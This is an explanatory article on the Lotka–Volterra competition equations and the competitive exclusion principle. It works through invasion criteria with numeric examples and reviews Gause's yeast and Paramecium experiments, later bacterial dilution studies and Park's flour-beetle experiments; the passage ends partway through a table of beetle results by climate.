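# Lotka–Volterra competition equations and the competitive exclusion principle

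## The equations and the four ways a contest can end

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe how the numbers of two species change over time when each slows the growth of the other, usually because both need the same food, light or space. Depending on a few measurable quantities for each species, the equations predict one of four outcomes: species 1 drives out species 2, species 2 drives out species 1, both persist, or the winner depends on which species starts ahead. They are named after the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American mathematician Alfred Lotka, who worked separately. A different pair of equations, for predators and their prey, is also named after them.

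Ecologists connect the equations with the competitive exclusion principle, which says that two species that live in exactly the same way on the same limited resource cannot both persist. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) summarized this as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and thought it applied to economics and genetics as well as to ecology. The equations fit any two populations, living or not, that grow in proportion to their own size and run into a shared limit.

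### One species alone

A small population with plenty of resources grows at a rate proportional to its size. If N is the number of individuals and dN/dt is the number added per day, then dN/dt = rN, where r is the growth rate per individual under these conditions. With r = 0.1 per day, ten individuals add about one a day and a thousand add about a hundred.

No population keeps that up. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote down the simplest correction in 1838, and the Americans Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed found it again in 1920 without knowing of Verhulst's paper:

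dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

This is logistic growth. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which a species living alone stops growing. The Russian biologist Gause, who tested the theory on yeast and single-celled animals, described the bracket in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) as the share of "still vacant places". If K = 100 and r = 0.1 per day, a population of 10 has nine tenths of its places vacant and adds 0.9 individuals a day. At 50 it adds 2.5 a day, its fastest growth. At 90 it adds 0.9 a day again, and at 100 it stops growing. Above 100 the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

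### Adding a rival

Now put a second species in the same place. Its members use up some of the places that species 1 could have filled, so the bracket for species 1 has to count them too. It would be wrong to count them one for one, because an individual of species 2 may eat more or less than an individual of species 1, or eat partly different things. A conversion factor deals with this. The competition coefficient α12 is how much one individual of species 2 holds back species 1, counted in individuals of species 1. If α12 is 2, as LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* puts it, each individual of species 2 interferes with species 1 as if it were two of species 1's own. If α12 is ½, it takes two of them to do the damage of one. The coefficient α21 measures the reverse effect, and the two need not be equal. The equations are then

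dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − (N1 + α12N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2N2(1 − (N2 + α21N1)/K2)

Gause gave a rough guide to the size of α. It is zero if the species occupy different niches, where a niche is the set of resources and conditions a species depends on. It is close to one if they share a niche and use it about equally well, and large if each member of the rival species eats a lot or pollutes its surroundings with waste.

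The coefficient combines all the harm one species does to the other, whatever its cause. Some of the harm may come from exploitative competition, in which each species harms the other only by using up a shared resource. Some may come from interference competition, in which one species harms the other directly, by attack, poison or blocking access. The equations predict the same outcome for two pairs of species with the same α's and K's, whichever kind of competition is involved.

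Gause credited Volterra with the first theoretical treatment, in 1926, of two species competing for common food, and Lotka with a further analysis in 1932. He added that the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane had pointed out in 1924 that one of two such competitors must displace the other. The principle is older than the equations. Hardin quotes the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell, who wrote in 1904 of two species with much the same food habits that "One will crowd out the other."

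### Zero-growth lines and the invasion criterion

To see where a contest ends, find the places where growth stops. Species 1 stops growing when its bracket is zero, which happens when

N1 + α12N2 = K1

This is a straight line on a graph with N1 on the horizontal axis and N2 on the vertical. It meets the horizontal axis at K1, where species 1 alone fills every place, and the vertical axis at K1/α12, the number of species 2 individuals that would fill every place if species 1 were absent. Species 1 grows below the line and shrinks above it. Species 2 has its own line, N2 + α21N1 = K2, which runs from K2/α21 on the horizontal axis to K2 on the vertical. Gause and the mathematician A. A. Witt developed this graphical method in 1935, and ecology courses still teach it.

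Two straight lines can lie in only a few ways relative to each other (leaving aside exact ties), and comparing their end points is enough to find out which way it is. Those comparisons have a biological meaning. Suppose species 2 has the place to itself and stands at K2, and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. They are too few to crowd one another, so N1 in the bracket is practically zero and each of them multiplies at the rate

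r1(1 − α12K2/K1)

Species 1 can increase from small numbers while species 2 is at carrying capacity if K1 exceeds α12K2. This condition is called the invasion criterion. Species 2 meets its own criterion if K2 exceeds α21K1. Each species either can or cannot invade, so there are four combinations. The table shows all four for K1 = 100 and K2 = 80, changing only the competition coefficients.

| α12 | α21 | Can species 1 invade? | Can species 2 invade? | Outcome |
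|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes: 100 is more than 40 | No: 80 is less than 90 | Exclusion, species 1 wins |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | No: 100 is less than 120 | Yes: 80 is more than 50 | Exclusion, species 2 wins |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes: 100 is more than 40 | Yes: 80 is more than 50 | Stable coexistence, at 80 and 40 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | No: 100 is less than 120 | No: 80 is less than 120 | Founder control |

Ecologists often count each population as a fraction of its own K. The coefficient for species 1 then becomes α12K2/K1 and the threshold becomes 1, which is why many papers say that two species coexist when both coefficients are below 1. That rule fails in the plain units used here, where species 2 disappears even though the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.9.

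### Exclusion

Exclusion happens when one species passes the invasion criterion and the other fails it and disappears. In the top row of the table, an individual of species 1 harms species 2 slightly less than species 2's own members harm each other. But the 100 individuals of species 1 together take up the equivalent of 90 places, and species 2 has only 80.

The losing species disappears slowly. Once species 2 is rare and species 1 is near 100, species 2 has a per-capita growth rate of r2(1 − 90/80), or −0.125 times r2. If r2 is 0.1 a day, the population shrinks by 1.25% a day and halves about every 55 days. A population of ten would fall to one in about six months. An observer who watched for two weeks might well conclude that the two species were coexisting.

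The species with the larger carrying capacity does not always win. In the second row, species 2 has a carrying capacity of 80 and species 1 has 100, but species 2 wins because each of its members slows species 1's growth as much as 1.5 members of species 1 would.

### Coexistence

Stable coexistence is the outcome in which each species passes the invasion criterion, so that both persist. Whichever one becomes rare recovers. The numbers at which they settle are where the two zero-growth lines cross. Substituting N2 = K2 − α21N1 into the line for species 1 gives

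N1* = (K1 − α12K2)/(1 − α12α21)

and by the same route

N2* = (K2 − α21K1)/(1 − α12α21)

When both coefficients are 0.5, the numerator of the first fraction is 100 − 40 = 60 and the denominator is 0.75, so species 1 settles at 80. Species 2 settles at 30/0.75 = 40. Each species has fewer members than it would have alone, but their total of 120 is more than either could reach alone, because they use partly different resources.

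The two species coexist when each one reduces its own growth more than the other's, with each reduction measured as a share of the affected species' maximum growth rate. One more individual of species 1 takes 1/K1, or 1%, off the growth of species 1, and α21/K2, about 0.6%, off the growth of species 2. One more individual of species 2 takes 1.25% off its own growth and 0.5% off the growth of species 1. If α21 rises to 0.9, an individual of species 1 takes about 1.1% off the growth of species 2 but only 1% off its own, and species 1 excludes species 2.

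The exclusion principle follows from the same algebra. Suppose the two species live on one resource in exactly the same way, except that an individual of species 2 uses c times as much of it as an individual of species 1. Then α12 is c and α21 is 1/c. Their product is 1, so the zero-growth lines are parallel and never cross, leaving no point at which both species could settle. Volterra's own equations cover just this case, in which both species draw down a common food supply and respond to the total drawn.

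If c is 0.5 and the carrying capacities are the same as before, species 2 stops growing when total use, counted in individuals of species 1, reaches 40, and species 1 grows until it reaches 100. Between 40 and 100, species 2 shrinks while species 1 still grows, whatever the starting numbers. Gause's remark that his equations allow no equilibrium between the competitors is correct for species that share one niche, but not for the equations in general, as the third row of the table shows.

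The one exception is a perfect tie, in which K1 equals c times K2 and the two lines coincide. Hardin ruled it out with what he called the axiom of inequality, that no two things or processes in the real world are precisely equal. He pictured a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their joint holdings reach two million dollars, the bank takes back one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money. This is correct, but it can take a very long time. With interest paid once a year, the ratio between the two accounts doubles about every 7,000 years. There is a long-running dispute over whether observation could ever refute a principle that allows such delays and whose defenders can look for a hidden difference whenever two species do coexist.

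### Founder control

In founder control, neither species can invade the other, so the winner depends on their starting numbers. Microbiologists call this bistability. With coefficients of 1.5 and 1.2, each species reduces its rival's growth more than its own. Each individual of species 1 reduces species 2's growth by 1.5% and its own species' growth by 1%, while each individual of species 2 reduces species 1's growth by 1.5% and its own species' growth by 1.25%. Poison or direct attack can produce coefficients like these.

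The zero-growth lines still cross, at 25 of species 1 and 50 of species 2. The formula for N1* still gives the right number because the numerator and denominator are both negative. Two populations placed exactly at the crossing point would stay there, but any disturbance sends them towards either 100 of species 1 and none of species 2, or 80 of species 2 and none of species 1. Cinvestav Monterrey's *Competitive Lotka-Volterra Model* shows that a dividing line runs through the crossing point and the origin of the graph. Which species survives depends on the side of that line where the populations start.

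### When growth rates matter

The invasion criterion depends on K1, K2 and the two competition coefficients, but not on r. Because r multiplies the whole bracket, a higher r makes a growing species grow faster and a shrinking species shrink faster. It doesn't change the regime, meaning the region of parameter values that gives one of the four outcomes. If r2 were 0.2 a day instead of 0.1 in the exclusion example, species 2 would still be excluded, but its population would halve every 28 days instead of every 55.

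Under founder control, r matters more because it shapes the dividing line. If both species have the same r, the line is straight, and in the example it runs through every point where species 2 is twice as numerous as species 1. Species 2 therefore wins from a start of 2 of species 1 and 5 of species 2. But if r is 0.2 a day for species 1 and 0.1 for species 2, species 1 overtakes species 2 from the same start in under two weeks, while both are still too scarce to crowd each other much, and goes on to win.

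Growth rates also matter when something removes the same constant fraction of both populations, such as a harvest, a predator with no preference or a current that washes individuals away. If the loss rate is m, subtracting mN1 from the right-hand side of the first equation and rearranging gives the same equation with r1 − m in place of r1 and K1(1 − m/r1) in place of K1. The competition coefficients do not change, but each K shrinks, and the K of the slower-growing species shrinks by a larger fraction.

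That can reverse a result. In the exclusion example, with α12 = 0.5 and α21 = 0.9, suppose species 1, the winner, grows more slowly, with r1 = 0.05 a day against r2 = 0.1. Species 1 still wins while losses stay below 1% a day. At 2% a day, its carrying capacity has dropped from 100 to 60 and that of species 2 from 80 to 64. Each species now meets the invasion criterion, and they coexist at about 51 and 18. At 4% a day, the carrying capacities are 20 and 48. Species 1 no longer meets the criterion, since 20 is less than half of 48, and it disappears, although alone it could have persisted at 20.

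In his 2012 paper *The struggle for existence*, which shares its title with Gause's book, the evolutionary biologist James Mallet argued that the notion of carrying capacity has misled generations of ecologists into treating K as a stock of resources. In the older form of the logistic equation, growth per individual is r minus a crowding term proportional to N. K is the value of N at which the two balance, not a fixed ceiling, so anything that lowers the net growth rate lowers K.

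Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, tested how losses affect competition among five species of soil bacteria. They grew the species in pairs and each day moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium, discarding the rest. The dilutions ranged from tenfold, which discards 90% of the cells, to a millionfold. At the lowest dilution, the slower grower excluded the faster in seven of the ten pairs, and the other three pairs coexisted. Heavier dilution favoured the faster grower, as the equations predict.

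The slowest-growing of the five, *Pseudomonas veronii*, drove out *Enterobacter aerogenes* at tenfold dilution, coexisted with it at intermediate dilutions, and lost at ten-thousandfold, where it could have survived alone. Against *Pseudomonas citronellolis* it also went from winner to loser, but passed through founder control instead of coexistence. At hundredfold dilution, however, cultures of this pair that started with mostly *P. citronellolis* kept a small share of *P. veronii*, while other starts ended in exclusion. Two straight zero-growth lines cannot produce both outcomes at the same dilution.

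A follow-up experiment tested the straight lines more severely. If effects simply add up, a loss rate that alternates between two values should have the same result as a steady loss at their average. *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment* (Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues, 2020) tested this by pairing *P. veronii* with the faster-growing *Pseudomonas putida*. *P. veronii* won at tenfold dilution from every starting mix, and *P. putida* won at ten-thousandfold. Alternating the two dilutions daily produced founder control, which neither produces alone, and so did a constant dilution at their average. Two constant dilutions gave founder control, and the dividing line at the heavier one was shifted in favour of *P. putida*. The simple equations therefore described these bacteria in a flask fairly well.

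### What the equations assume

They do well there partly because a shaken flask comes close to meeting their conditions. Elsewhere at least one of the following usually fails.

- Constant coefficients. Each K and each α is one fixed number, the same in summer and winter and at high and low density. A change of temperature or food supply can move a pair of species from one regime to another.
- Straight-line effects. Every added individual takes the same amount off the growth rate, whether it is the tenth or the ninetieth. Mallet notes that real growth curves are often skewed, and that some populations shrink when they are very sparse, because mates are hard to find or group defence breaks down. The proofs of exclusion lean on the straight line too. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, pointed out that earlier attempts to prove that species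 cannot outnumber their resources all assumed it, and built a model without it in which any number of species live on four resources.
- Perfect mixing. Every individual affects every other equally, so a weaker competitor has no corner to retreat to.
- No evolution. The r, K and α of a species never change, so a losing species cannot shift to another food before it disappears.
- Harm in both directions. Both coefficients are above zero. When one of them falls to zero the result is amensalism, the extreme of unequal competition, in which one side is harmed and the other is unaffected. If species 1 has no effect on species 2, then species 2 settles at 80 whatever happens, and species 1 persists only if K1 exceeds α12K2. With α12 at 0.5 it would live on at 60, and with α12 at 1.5 it would vanish.

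The equations also treat all members of a species as alike. Ayala, Gilpin and Ehrenfeld objected in 1973 that the equations ignore the age of organisms, a criticism that applies equally to the logistic equation, which the competition model extends. In the model, crowding affects growth immediately, whereas a real population may take a generation to respond. The model leaves out chance, which matters most when numbers are small, as they are when a species is invading or nearing extinction.

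## Yeast and Paramecium in Gause's test tubes, 1930 to 1935

Gause began testing the competition equations in 1930 at the Zoological Institute of the University of Moscow. He complained that biologists had argued about the struggle for existence since Darwin but had hardly ever experimented on it, least of all with animals. He put two species into a small vessel, kept the conditions steady and counted both populations. In some experiments he added nothing after the start, so the two species shared a fixed food supply until growth stopped. In others he replaced the food every day, which left time for one species to displace the other. He grew his yeasts the first way, in closed vessels. He mostly renewed the food for *Paramecium*, the single-celled animals that ecologists remember him for.

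### Two yeasts and their alcohol

One yeast was *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which bakers and brewers use. The other came from a Moscow collection under the name *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*. Gause later learned that it was a much smaller budding yeast of some other species, but he kept the name.

Gause boiled dried beer yeast in water, filtered the liquid, added 5% sugar and poured ten cubic centimetres into each vessel. In narrow test tubes the liquid stood eight centimetres deep, so the yeast got almost no oxygen. In flat-bottomed flasks it was less than a centimetre deep, so some air reached the cells. He kept all the vessels at 28°C.

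Gause used each tube only once because opening it risked contamination. For every reading he pooled samples from three tubes of the same age, killed the cells with sulphuric acid and counted them on a ruled slide under a microscope. He used 111 vessels in the 1931 experiments and 168 in those of 1932. Cell numbers were a poor measure of how much each species consumed, since about three and a half cells of the smaller yeast had the same total volume as one *Saccharomyces* cell. He therefore spun the yeast down in a graduated tube and converted his counts to volumes. All the yeast figures below are in these volume units.

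Gause chose yeast because a single substance, alcohol, seemed to stop its growth. When short of oxygen, yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and it stops growing while plenty of sugar is left. The biologist Richards had found that the alcohol kills young buds as they separate from the mother cell. Klem saw no effect from less than 3% alcohol, but in Gause's medium 1% lowered the final population considerably. Because alcohol is a poison, competition through it counts as interference competition, though each yeast also poisons itself.

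Grown alone in the deep tubes in 1931, *Saccharomyces* had a carrying capacity (K) of 13.0 and a growth rate (r) of 0.218 per hour. *Schizosaccharomyces* had a carrying capacity of 5.8 and a growth rate of 0.061. Gause estimated K from the plateau of each growth curve, then plotted the logarithm of (K − N)/N against time. Under logistic growth, this plot is a straight line whose slope gives r.

Gause had to estimate the competition coefficients from the mixed cultures. With *Saccharomyces* as species 1, he wrote α for α12 and β for α21. He drew a tangent to one species' growth curve to find its growth rate, then solved the equation for the coefficient, the only unknown left. For example, at hour 20 his calculated curve for 1931 has 6.28 units of *Saccharomyces* and 1.01 of *Schizosaccharomyces*, with *Saccharomyces* growing by 0.373 units an hour. That is 0.059 per unit, or 27% of its maximum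 rate, so 27% of its 13.0 places, or 3.54, are still vacant. *Saccharomyces* fills 6.28 places, so the 1.01 units of *Schizosaccharomyces* must take up the remaining 3.18. Dividing 3.18 by 1.01 gives an α of 3.15.

So α was 3.15, and by the same method β was 0.439. A unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* about three times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did. A unit of *Saccharomyces* held back *Schizosaccharomyces* less than half as much as a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* did. These estimates were rough. The figure for β was the average of 0.501, 0.349 and 0.467, and the values of α varied more.

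Gause then ran the equations forward by hand in ten-hour steps, and the curves matched his measurements. The match is weak evidence for the equations, because he had taken the coefficients from the same mixed cultures. His second check was much better because it estimated the coefficients without using mixed cultures. If alcohol alone stops growth, α should equal the alcohol produced per unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* divided by the alcohol produced per unit of *Saccharomyces*. The amounts were 0.247% and 0.113%, which gives 2.186 for α and 0.457 for β. The value for β agrees well with the mixed cultures, but the value for α is well below the 3.15 they gave. Gause concluded that *Schizosaccharomyces* also released small amounts of other waste that harmed its rival.

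In 1932 Gause repeated the work with a new batch of beer yeast. In the deep tubes, both carrying capacities were about half their earlier values, at 6.25 and 3.0, but the competition coefficients hardly changed, at 3.05 and 0.400. The results changed much more in the flasks, where the yeast had some air. *Schizosaccharomyces* grew more than four times as fast there as it did without air. The carrying capacities were 9.8 and 6.9, α was 1.25 and β was 0.85. The coefficients calculated from alcohol output were 1.25 and 0.80. He thought the theory was fully confirmed only under these conditions, with alcohol accounting for nearly all the competition.

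### What the yeast figures predict

The calculation in the table applies the invasion criterion to Gause's figures to work out which yeast would win in the long run. Gause never asked this question or did the calculation himself.

| Cultures | K, *Saccharomyces* | K, *Schizosaccharomyces* | α | β | Can *Saccharomyces* invade? | Can *Schizosaccharomyces* invade? | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
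| 1931, almost no air, from mixed cultures | 13.0 | 5.8 | 3.15 | 0.439 | No: 13.0 is less than 18.3 | Yes: 5.8 is more than 5.7 | *Schizosaccharomyces* |
| 1931, almost no air, from alcohol output | 13.0 | 5.8 | 2.186 | 0.457 | Yes: 13.0 is more than 12.7 | No: 5.8 is less than 5.9 | *Saccharomyces* |
| 1932, almost no air, from mixed cultures | 6.25 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 0.400 | No: 6.25 is less than 9.15 | Yes: 3.0 is more than 2.5 | *Schizosaccharomyces* |
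| 1932, some air, from mixed cultures | 9.8 | 6.9 | 1.25 | 0.85 | Yes: 9.8 is more than 8.6 | No: 6.9 is less than 8.3 | *Saccharomyces* |

Without air, the equations fitted to the mixed cultures predict a win for the yeast that grows less than a third as fast as its rival and reaches less than half its volume. It wins because each unit of it inhibits the rival so strongly. However, if β were 0.467 or 0.501, two of Gause's three readings, the 1931 result would change to founder control. The 1932 cultures also favor the slower yeast, by a wider margin.

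When alcohol is the only limit, the criterion reduces to comparing the alcohol concentrations at which the two yeasts stop growing, because the yeast that tolerates more alcohol goes on growing after the other has stopped. Each concentration is the yeast's carrying capacity multiplied by its alcohol output per unit. In 1931 *Saccharomyces* stopped at 1.47% and *Schizosaccharomyces* at 1.43%, a gap far smaller than the scatter in the alcohol measurements. In the deep tubes of 1932 both stopped at 1.53%. Only the flasks gave a clear difference, 2.03% against 1.78%, and there the mixed cultures indicated the same winner as the alcohol concentrations.

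Gause's cultures ended too early to test the equations' long-term prediction. In his calculated 1931 run, which started from equal amounts, *Saccharomyces* reached 9.1 units and *Schizosaccharomyces* 1.2 after 40 hours. By then *Saccharomyces* had no places left, while *Schizosaccharomyces* still had about a tenth of its own places free. If the equations are run further, *Schizosaccharomyces* slowly increases and *Saccharomyces* declines, nearly disappearing after well over a week. This cannot happen in the same way in a closed tube, because the alcohol stays in the tube and the cells stop growing. Gause allowed for that by setting any negative growth rate to zero. He therefore measured how two yeasts divide a fixed supply, which gives the faster grower a large advantage regardless of the long-term outcome predicted by the invasion criterion.

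### Paramecium aurelia and Paramecium caudatum

To watch one species displace another, Gause needed a food supply that did not run out. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, which multiply uncontrolled in ordinary broth. He therefore grew a single species, *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, on a solid plate, lifted off a fixed amount with a wire loop and stirred it into a weak salt solution in which the bacteria barely multiply. Each tube held five cubic centimetres and started with 20 animals of one species, or 20 of each. Every day he stirred the tube, took out half a cubic centimetre, counted the animals in it and threw the sample away. Then he spun the tube so that the animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh food. Every other day he also washed the animals in clean salt solution to remove waste.

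In the first series he followed 21 tubes for 25 days, three of them with *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* together. He counted each *P. aurelia* as 0.39 of a *P. caudatum* to allow for its smaller volume. In the mixed tubes, the two species grew for about eight days, until they had taken up all the food. *P. caudatum* then declined from an average of 124 animals per sample on day 8 to 20 on day 25, while *P. aurelia* rose from 221 to 350. When grown alone, *P. caudatum* numbered about 180 on the last day.

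Gause suspected that the salt solution was too acidic for the animals and that the bacteria were too dense for food to be the only limit. For a second series he adjusted the acidity, used less food and isolated new strains. Doubling the food now roughly doubled the populations, from 64 to 137 units for *P. caudatum* and from 105 to 195 for *P. aurelia*, as expected if food sets the carrying capacity. On the weaker, "half-strength" food, *P. aurelia* had a growth rate of 1.1244 per day and *P. caudatum* 0.7944.

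Gause calculated the competition coefficients from cultures of each species grown alone. The same daily ration supported 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, so a unit of *P. caudatum* must eat 105/64, or 1.64, times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. With *P. aurelia* as species 1, α is 1.64 and β is its inverse, 0.61. On day 5 the mixed cultures held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Counting each unit of *P. caudatum* as 1.64 of *P. aurelia* gives a total of 106, about the 105 that the ration could support, so by then the two species were using all the food.

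With these figures, neither species has a competitive advantage. *P. aurelia* can invade if 105 exceeds 1.64 times 64, which is also 105, and *P. caudatum* can invade if 64 exceeds 0.61 times 105, which is also 64. The values match because Gause defined the coefficients as the ratio of the two carrying capacities. The equations therefore predict that a mixture of 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum* would persist indefinitely, despite the higher growth rate of *P. aurelia*. In the experiment, however, *P. caudatum* disappeared, and by day 16 Gause's half-strength samples contained none.

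Daily sampling breaks the tie between the two species. Removing a tenth of the animals once a day amounts to a steady loss of about 10.5% a day, which lowers each carrying capacity to K(1 − m/r), where m is the loss rate. That leaves *P. aurelia* with 95.2 and the slower-growing *P. caudatum* with 55.5. *P. aurelia* now meets the invasion criterion, since 95.2 is more than 1.64 times 55.5, or 91. *P. caudatum* fails it, since 55.5 is less than 0.61 times 95.2, or 58. *P. aurelia* therefore excludes *P. caudatum*.

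Gause gave much the same explanation in other terms. He argued that each daily sample made room for regrowth, and that *P. aurelia*, which grew back faster, replaced its own losses and also took some of the food *P. caudatum* had been using. He treated this regrowth as a new factor that entered only once the food was fully in use, and he calculated it in daily steps. Subtracting the loss rate from the equations includes the same effect in the ordinary invasion criterion and shows how much the result depended on his procedure. He wrote that a species with any advantage over another in a single niche will inevitably drive it out, but with his own coefficients and no sampling, a higher growth rate would not have driven out the slower-growing species.

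Gause wisely used the calculation only to predict the winner and left the speed of displacement to later research. In the half-strength tubes, *P. caudatum* fell from 21 animals per sample on day 8 to 3 on day 15, halving about every three days. With his coefficients and the daily removal, it should have halved about once a month, leaving about 18 on day 16. Sampling therefore explains why *P. caudatum* declined but only a small part of how fast, so something else must have been helping *P. aurelia* or hurting *P. caudatum*.

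Waste products are the most likely explanation. Gause thought that *P. aurelia* reached the larger volume because it resisted the waste of the bacterium he used as food. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) compared the two species further in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*. Without *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, *P. caudatum* grew faster and *P. aurelia* resisted waste better. They concluded that *P. caudatum* would win where the outcome depended on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* where it depended on resisting waste. By the same arithmetic, a daily removal that favoured *P. aurelia* in one medium would favour *P. caudatum* in the other.

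The coefficients also changed over time. For the first day or so, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone. To fit that period, Gause had to set β at about −1, meaning that *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum*. He thought the bacteria were too dense at first and that the extra animals reduced them to a better level. He switched to the food-based values from day 2 for *P. caudatum* and day 4 for *P. aurelia*, and called this a first approximation.

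Gause also wrote that one species always displaced the other completely. In his published counts for *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia*, he recorded this in only one of three series, when *P. caudatum* reached zero on half-strength food. On full-strength food, its count was still falling on day 16, when 9 animals per sample remained beside 294 of *P. aurelia*. In the first series, 20 remained after 25 days, and the count had wavered between 20 and 50 for most of the last week. Complete displacement is a reasonable reading of the other two declines.

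### Refitting the counts

Small errors in α and β could change the calculated outcome for half-strength food. With the daily removal included, lowering β from 0.61 to below 0.58 would produce coexistence, and raising α from 1.64 to above 1.71 would produce founder control. Gause read plateaus and tangents off a graph, which isn't precise enough to resolve differences of 5%.

Computers can now fit all the counts at once. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Gause's 'Struggle for Existence'* (Clark, Mühlbauer and Schulze, 2025) documents a free software package that contains Gause's data tables and functions for estimating r, K and the competition coefficients. The data include the yeast volumes and alcohol measurements, the counts for both *Paramecium* species alone and together, and the data on *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal that he set against them. A user can fit logistic growth to each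 species alone, then fit the competition equations to the mixture and measure how closely the curves follow the counts. The manual describes the food in the second *Paramecium* series as wild bacteria, but it was a single species that Gause had cultured for the purpose. This matters when refitting the data because his other experiments show how much the food could change the result.

### Changing the medium, and changing the partner

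Before he had worked out the loop method, Gause grew *P. caudatum* with *Stylonychia mytilus* in an oatmeal broth. He put five of each into a tube, added no further food and counted individuals. *Stylonychia* affected *P. caudatum* far more than *P. caudatum* affected it, with competition coefficients of 5.5 and 0.12 respectively.

In a denser oatmeal broth containing wild bacteria, the result reversed. *P. caudatum* strongly suppressed *Stylonychia*, which had almost no effect in return. Gause couldn't tell what had caused either result, though he guessed that food consumption explained the first. He said research with such poorly controlled media was at an "alchemical stage". When he later put a related species, *Stylonychia pustulata*, into the salt solution with either *Paramecium*, it lost every time. It also left some of its bacteria uneaten when grown alone, which suggested that its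 own waste was limiting its growth. A competition coefficient therefore applies to two species in a particular medium and may differ in another.

Replacing one of the species could also turn exclusion into coexistence. Gause's 1936 review of ecological communities, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, describes a mixture of *P. aurelia* with a third species, *P. bursaria*. He fed them bacteria, which float in the upper part of the tube, and yeast, which settles on the bottom. Both species could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria and *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast. The two coexisted stably, and when Gause disturbed their proportions, they returned to the same mixture.

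*Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a Macmillan textbook figure, gives the better-known version of the result, with *P. caudatum* in place of *P. aurelia*. In this version, *P. caudatum* died out in tubes with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but coexisted with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

*P. aurelia* was unusually sensitive to the waste of *P. bursaria*, and from some starting mixtures the two species settled at different proportions from usual. The simple competition equations cannot produce this result, so Gause and Witt had to add the sensitivity as a separate effect.

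In the same review Gause went from two species of protozoa to nine, growing them together on one yeast and two bacteria at six levels of acidity, which he set by adding phosphate. This time he put the animals back after counting them, so sampling removed nothing. On day 6 the communities differed only gradually from one level to the next, but by day 16 they had separated into two types. Without phosphate, *Holosticha* was abundant and *P. bursaria* scarce. At all five levels with phosphate, *Holosticha* did badly, and *P. bursaria* took its place and then began to crowd out *Halteria*. Grown alone, *P. bursaria* did about equally well with phosphate and without, so competition kept it scarce in the phosphate-free tubes. Gause compared volumes at the end and found that, at the lightest dose of phosphate, the 27 units of extra *P. bursaria* nearly made up for the 31 units of missing *Holosticha*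 and *Halteria*.

### What Gause claimed as a law

Ecologists later named the exclusion principle after Gause, but he applied it only to species that share a niche, a limit he repeated in 1936. He judged the displacement of *P. caudatum* to be "in complete agreement with the predictions of the mathematical theory". As further support, he cited commercial yoghurt production. Mixed bacterial cultures for souring milk lose their balance after a few transfers, so manufacturers keep each species in pure culture and mix them afresh.

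When Gause used the word "law" about these experiments, he meant the rule behind the competition equations, that a species reaches its potential rate of increase only to the extent that it has room left. He thought this law held for both the yeasts and *Paramecium*, provided that the experimenter worked out what "room" meant in each case. For the yeasts it was how far alcohol remained below its critical level, and for *Paramecium* it was the bacteria not yet eaten.

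Gause did not expect one equation to predict population sizes under all conditions, and wrote that a quantitative theory should cover only a period in which the same factors limit growth. He admitted in his preface that competition in his cultures often departed from the simple mathematics. He was even more cautious about nature, noting that one crayfish species sometimes replaced a competitor entirely, while closely related terns continued to live side by side in slightly different niches. He had designed his test tubes to contain only one niche, and he thought the theory very difficult to verify outdoors, where a species that loses in one niche may win in another.

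## Flour beetles: climate, chance and who arrives first

*P. aurelia* came out ahead of *P. caudatum* in all three of Gause's series. The American ecologist Thomas Park found a pair of species with no regular winner. From the 1930s to the 1970s he studied *Tribolium*, a genus of beetles about 4 mm long that infest flour and other stored grain. He chose two close relatives, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, to compete. In *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) trace the choice to Darwin's remark that the struggle is usually most severe between species of the same genus.

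These beetles live in and eat flour mixed with yeast, and at 30°C an egg becomes an adult in about a month. Park kept his vials at a fixed temperature and humidity and counted the beetles every 30 days, in some cases for five years. Each time, he sifted the flour through cloths of different mesh to separate the life stages, then put the beetles back into fresh flour. Gause had removed a tenth of his animals every day, which was enough to change the outcome of competition between his two species. Park's counts removed no beetles, so they could not affect the outcome in this way.

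### A parasite and six climates

In Park's first large experiment, published in 1948, some cultures carried *Adelina*, a single-celled parasite that sickens and kills flour beetles. *T. confusum* won 66 of the 74 mixed cultures with the parasite, while *T. castaneum* won 12 of the 18 without it. Only one species survived in each mixed culture. The parasite reversed the usual result because it harmed *T. castaneum* more. Extra deaths can also change the winner in the competition equations.

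In an experiment published in 1954, Park combined three temperatures with two humidities to make six climates. In each climate, he kept some vials with one species and others with equal starting numbers of both. The table follows Griesemer's *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology* (1988).

| Climate | Average number of *T. castaneum* alone | Average number of *T. confusum* alone | Mixed cultures won by *T. castaneum* | Mixed cultures won by *T. confusum* |
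|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C, 70% humidity | 38 | 41 | 100% | 0% |
| 34°C, 30% humidity | 10 | 24 | 10% | 90% |
| 29°C, 70% humidity | 50 | 33 | 86% | 14% |
| 29°C, 30% humidity | 19 | 30 | 13% | 87% |
| 24°C, 70% humidity | 45 | 28 | 29% | 71% |
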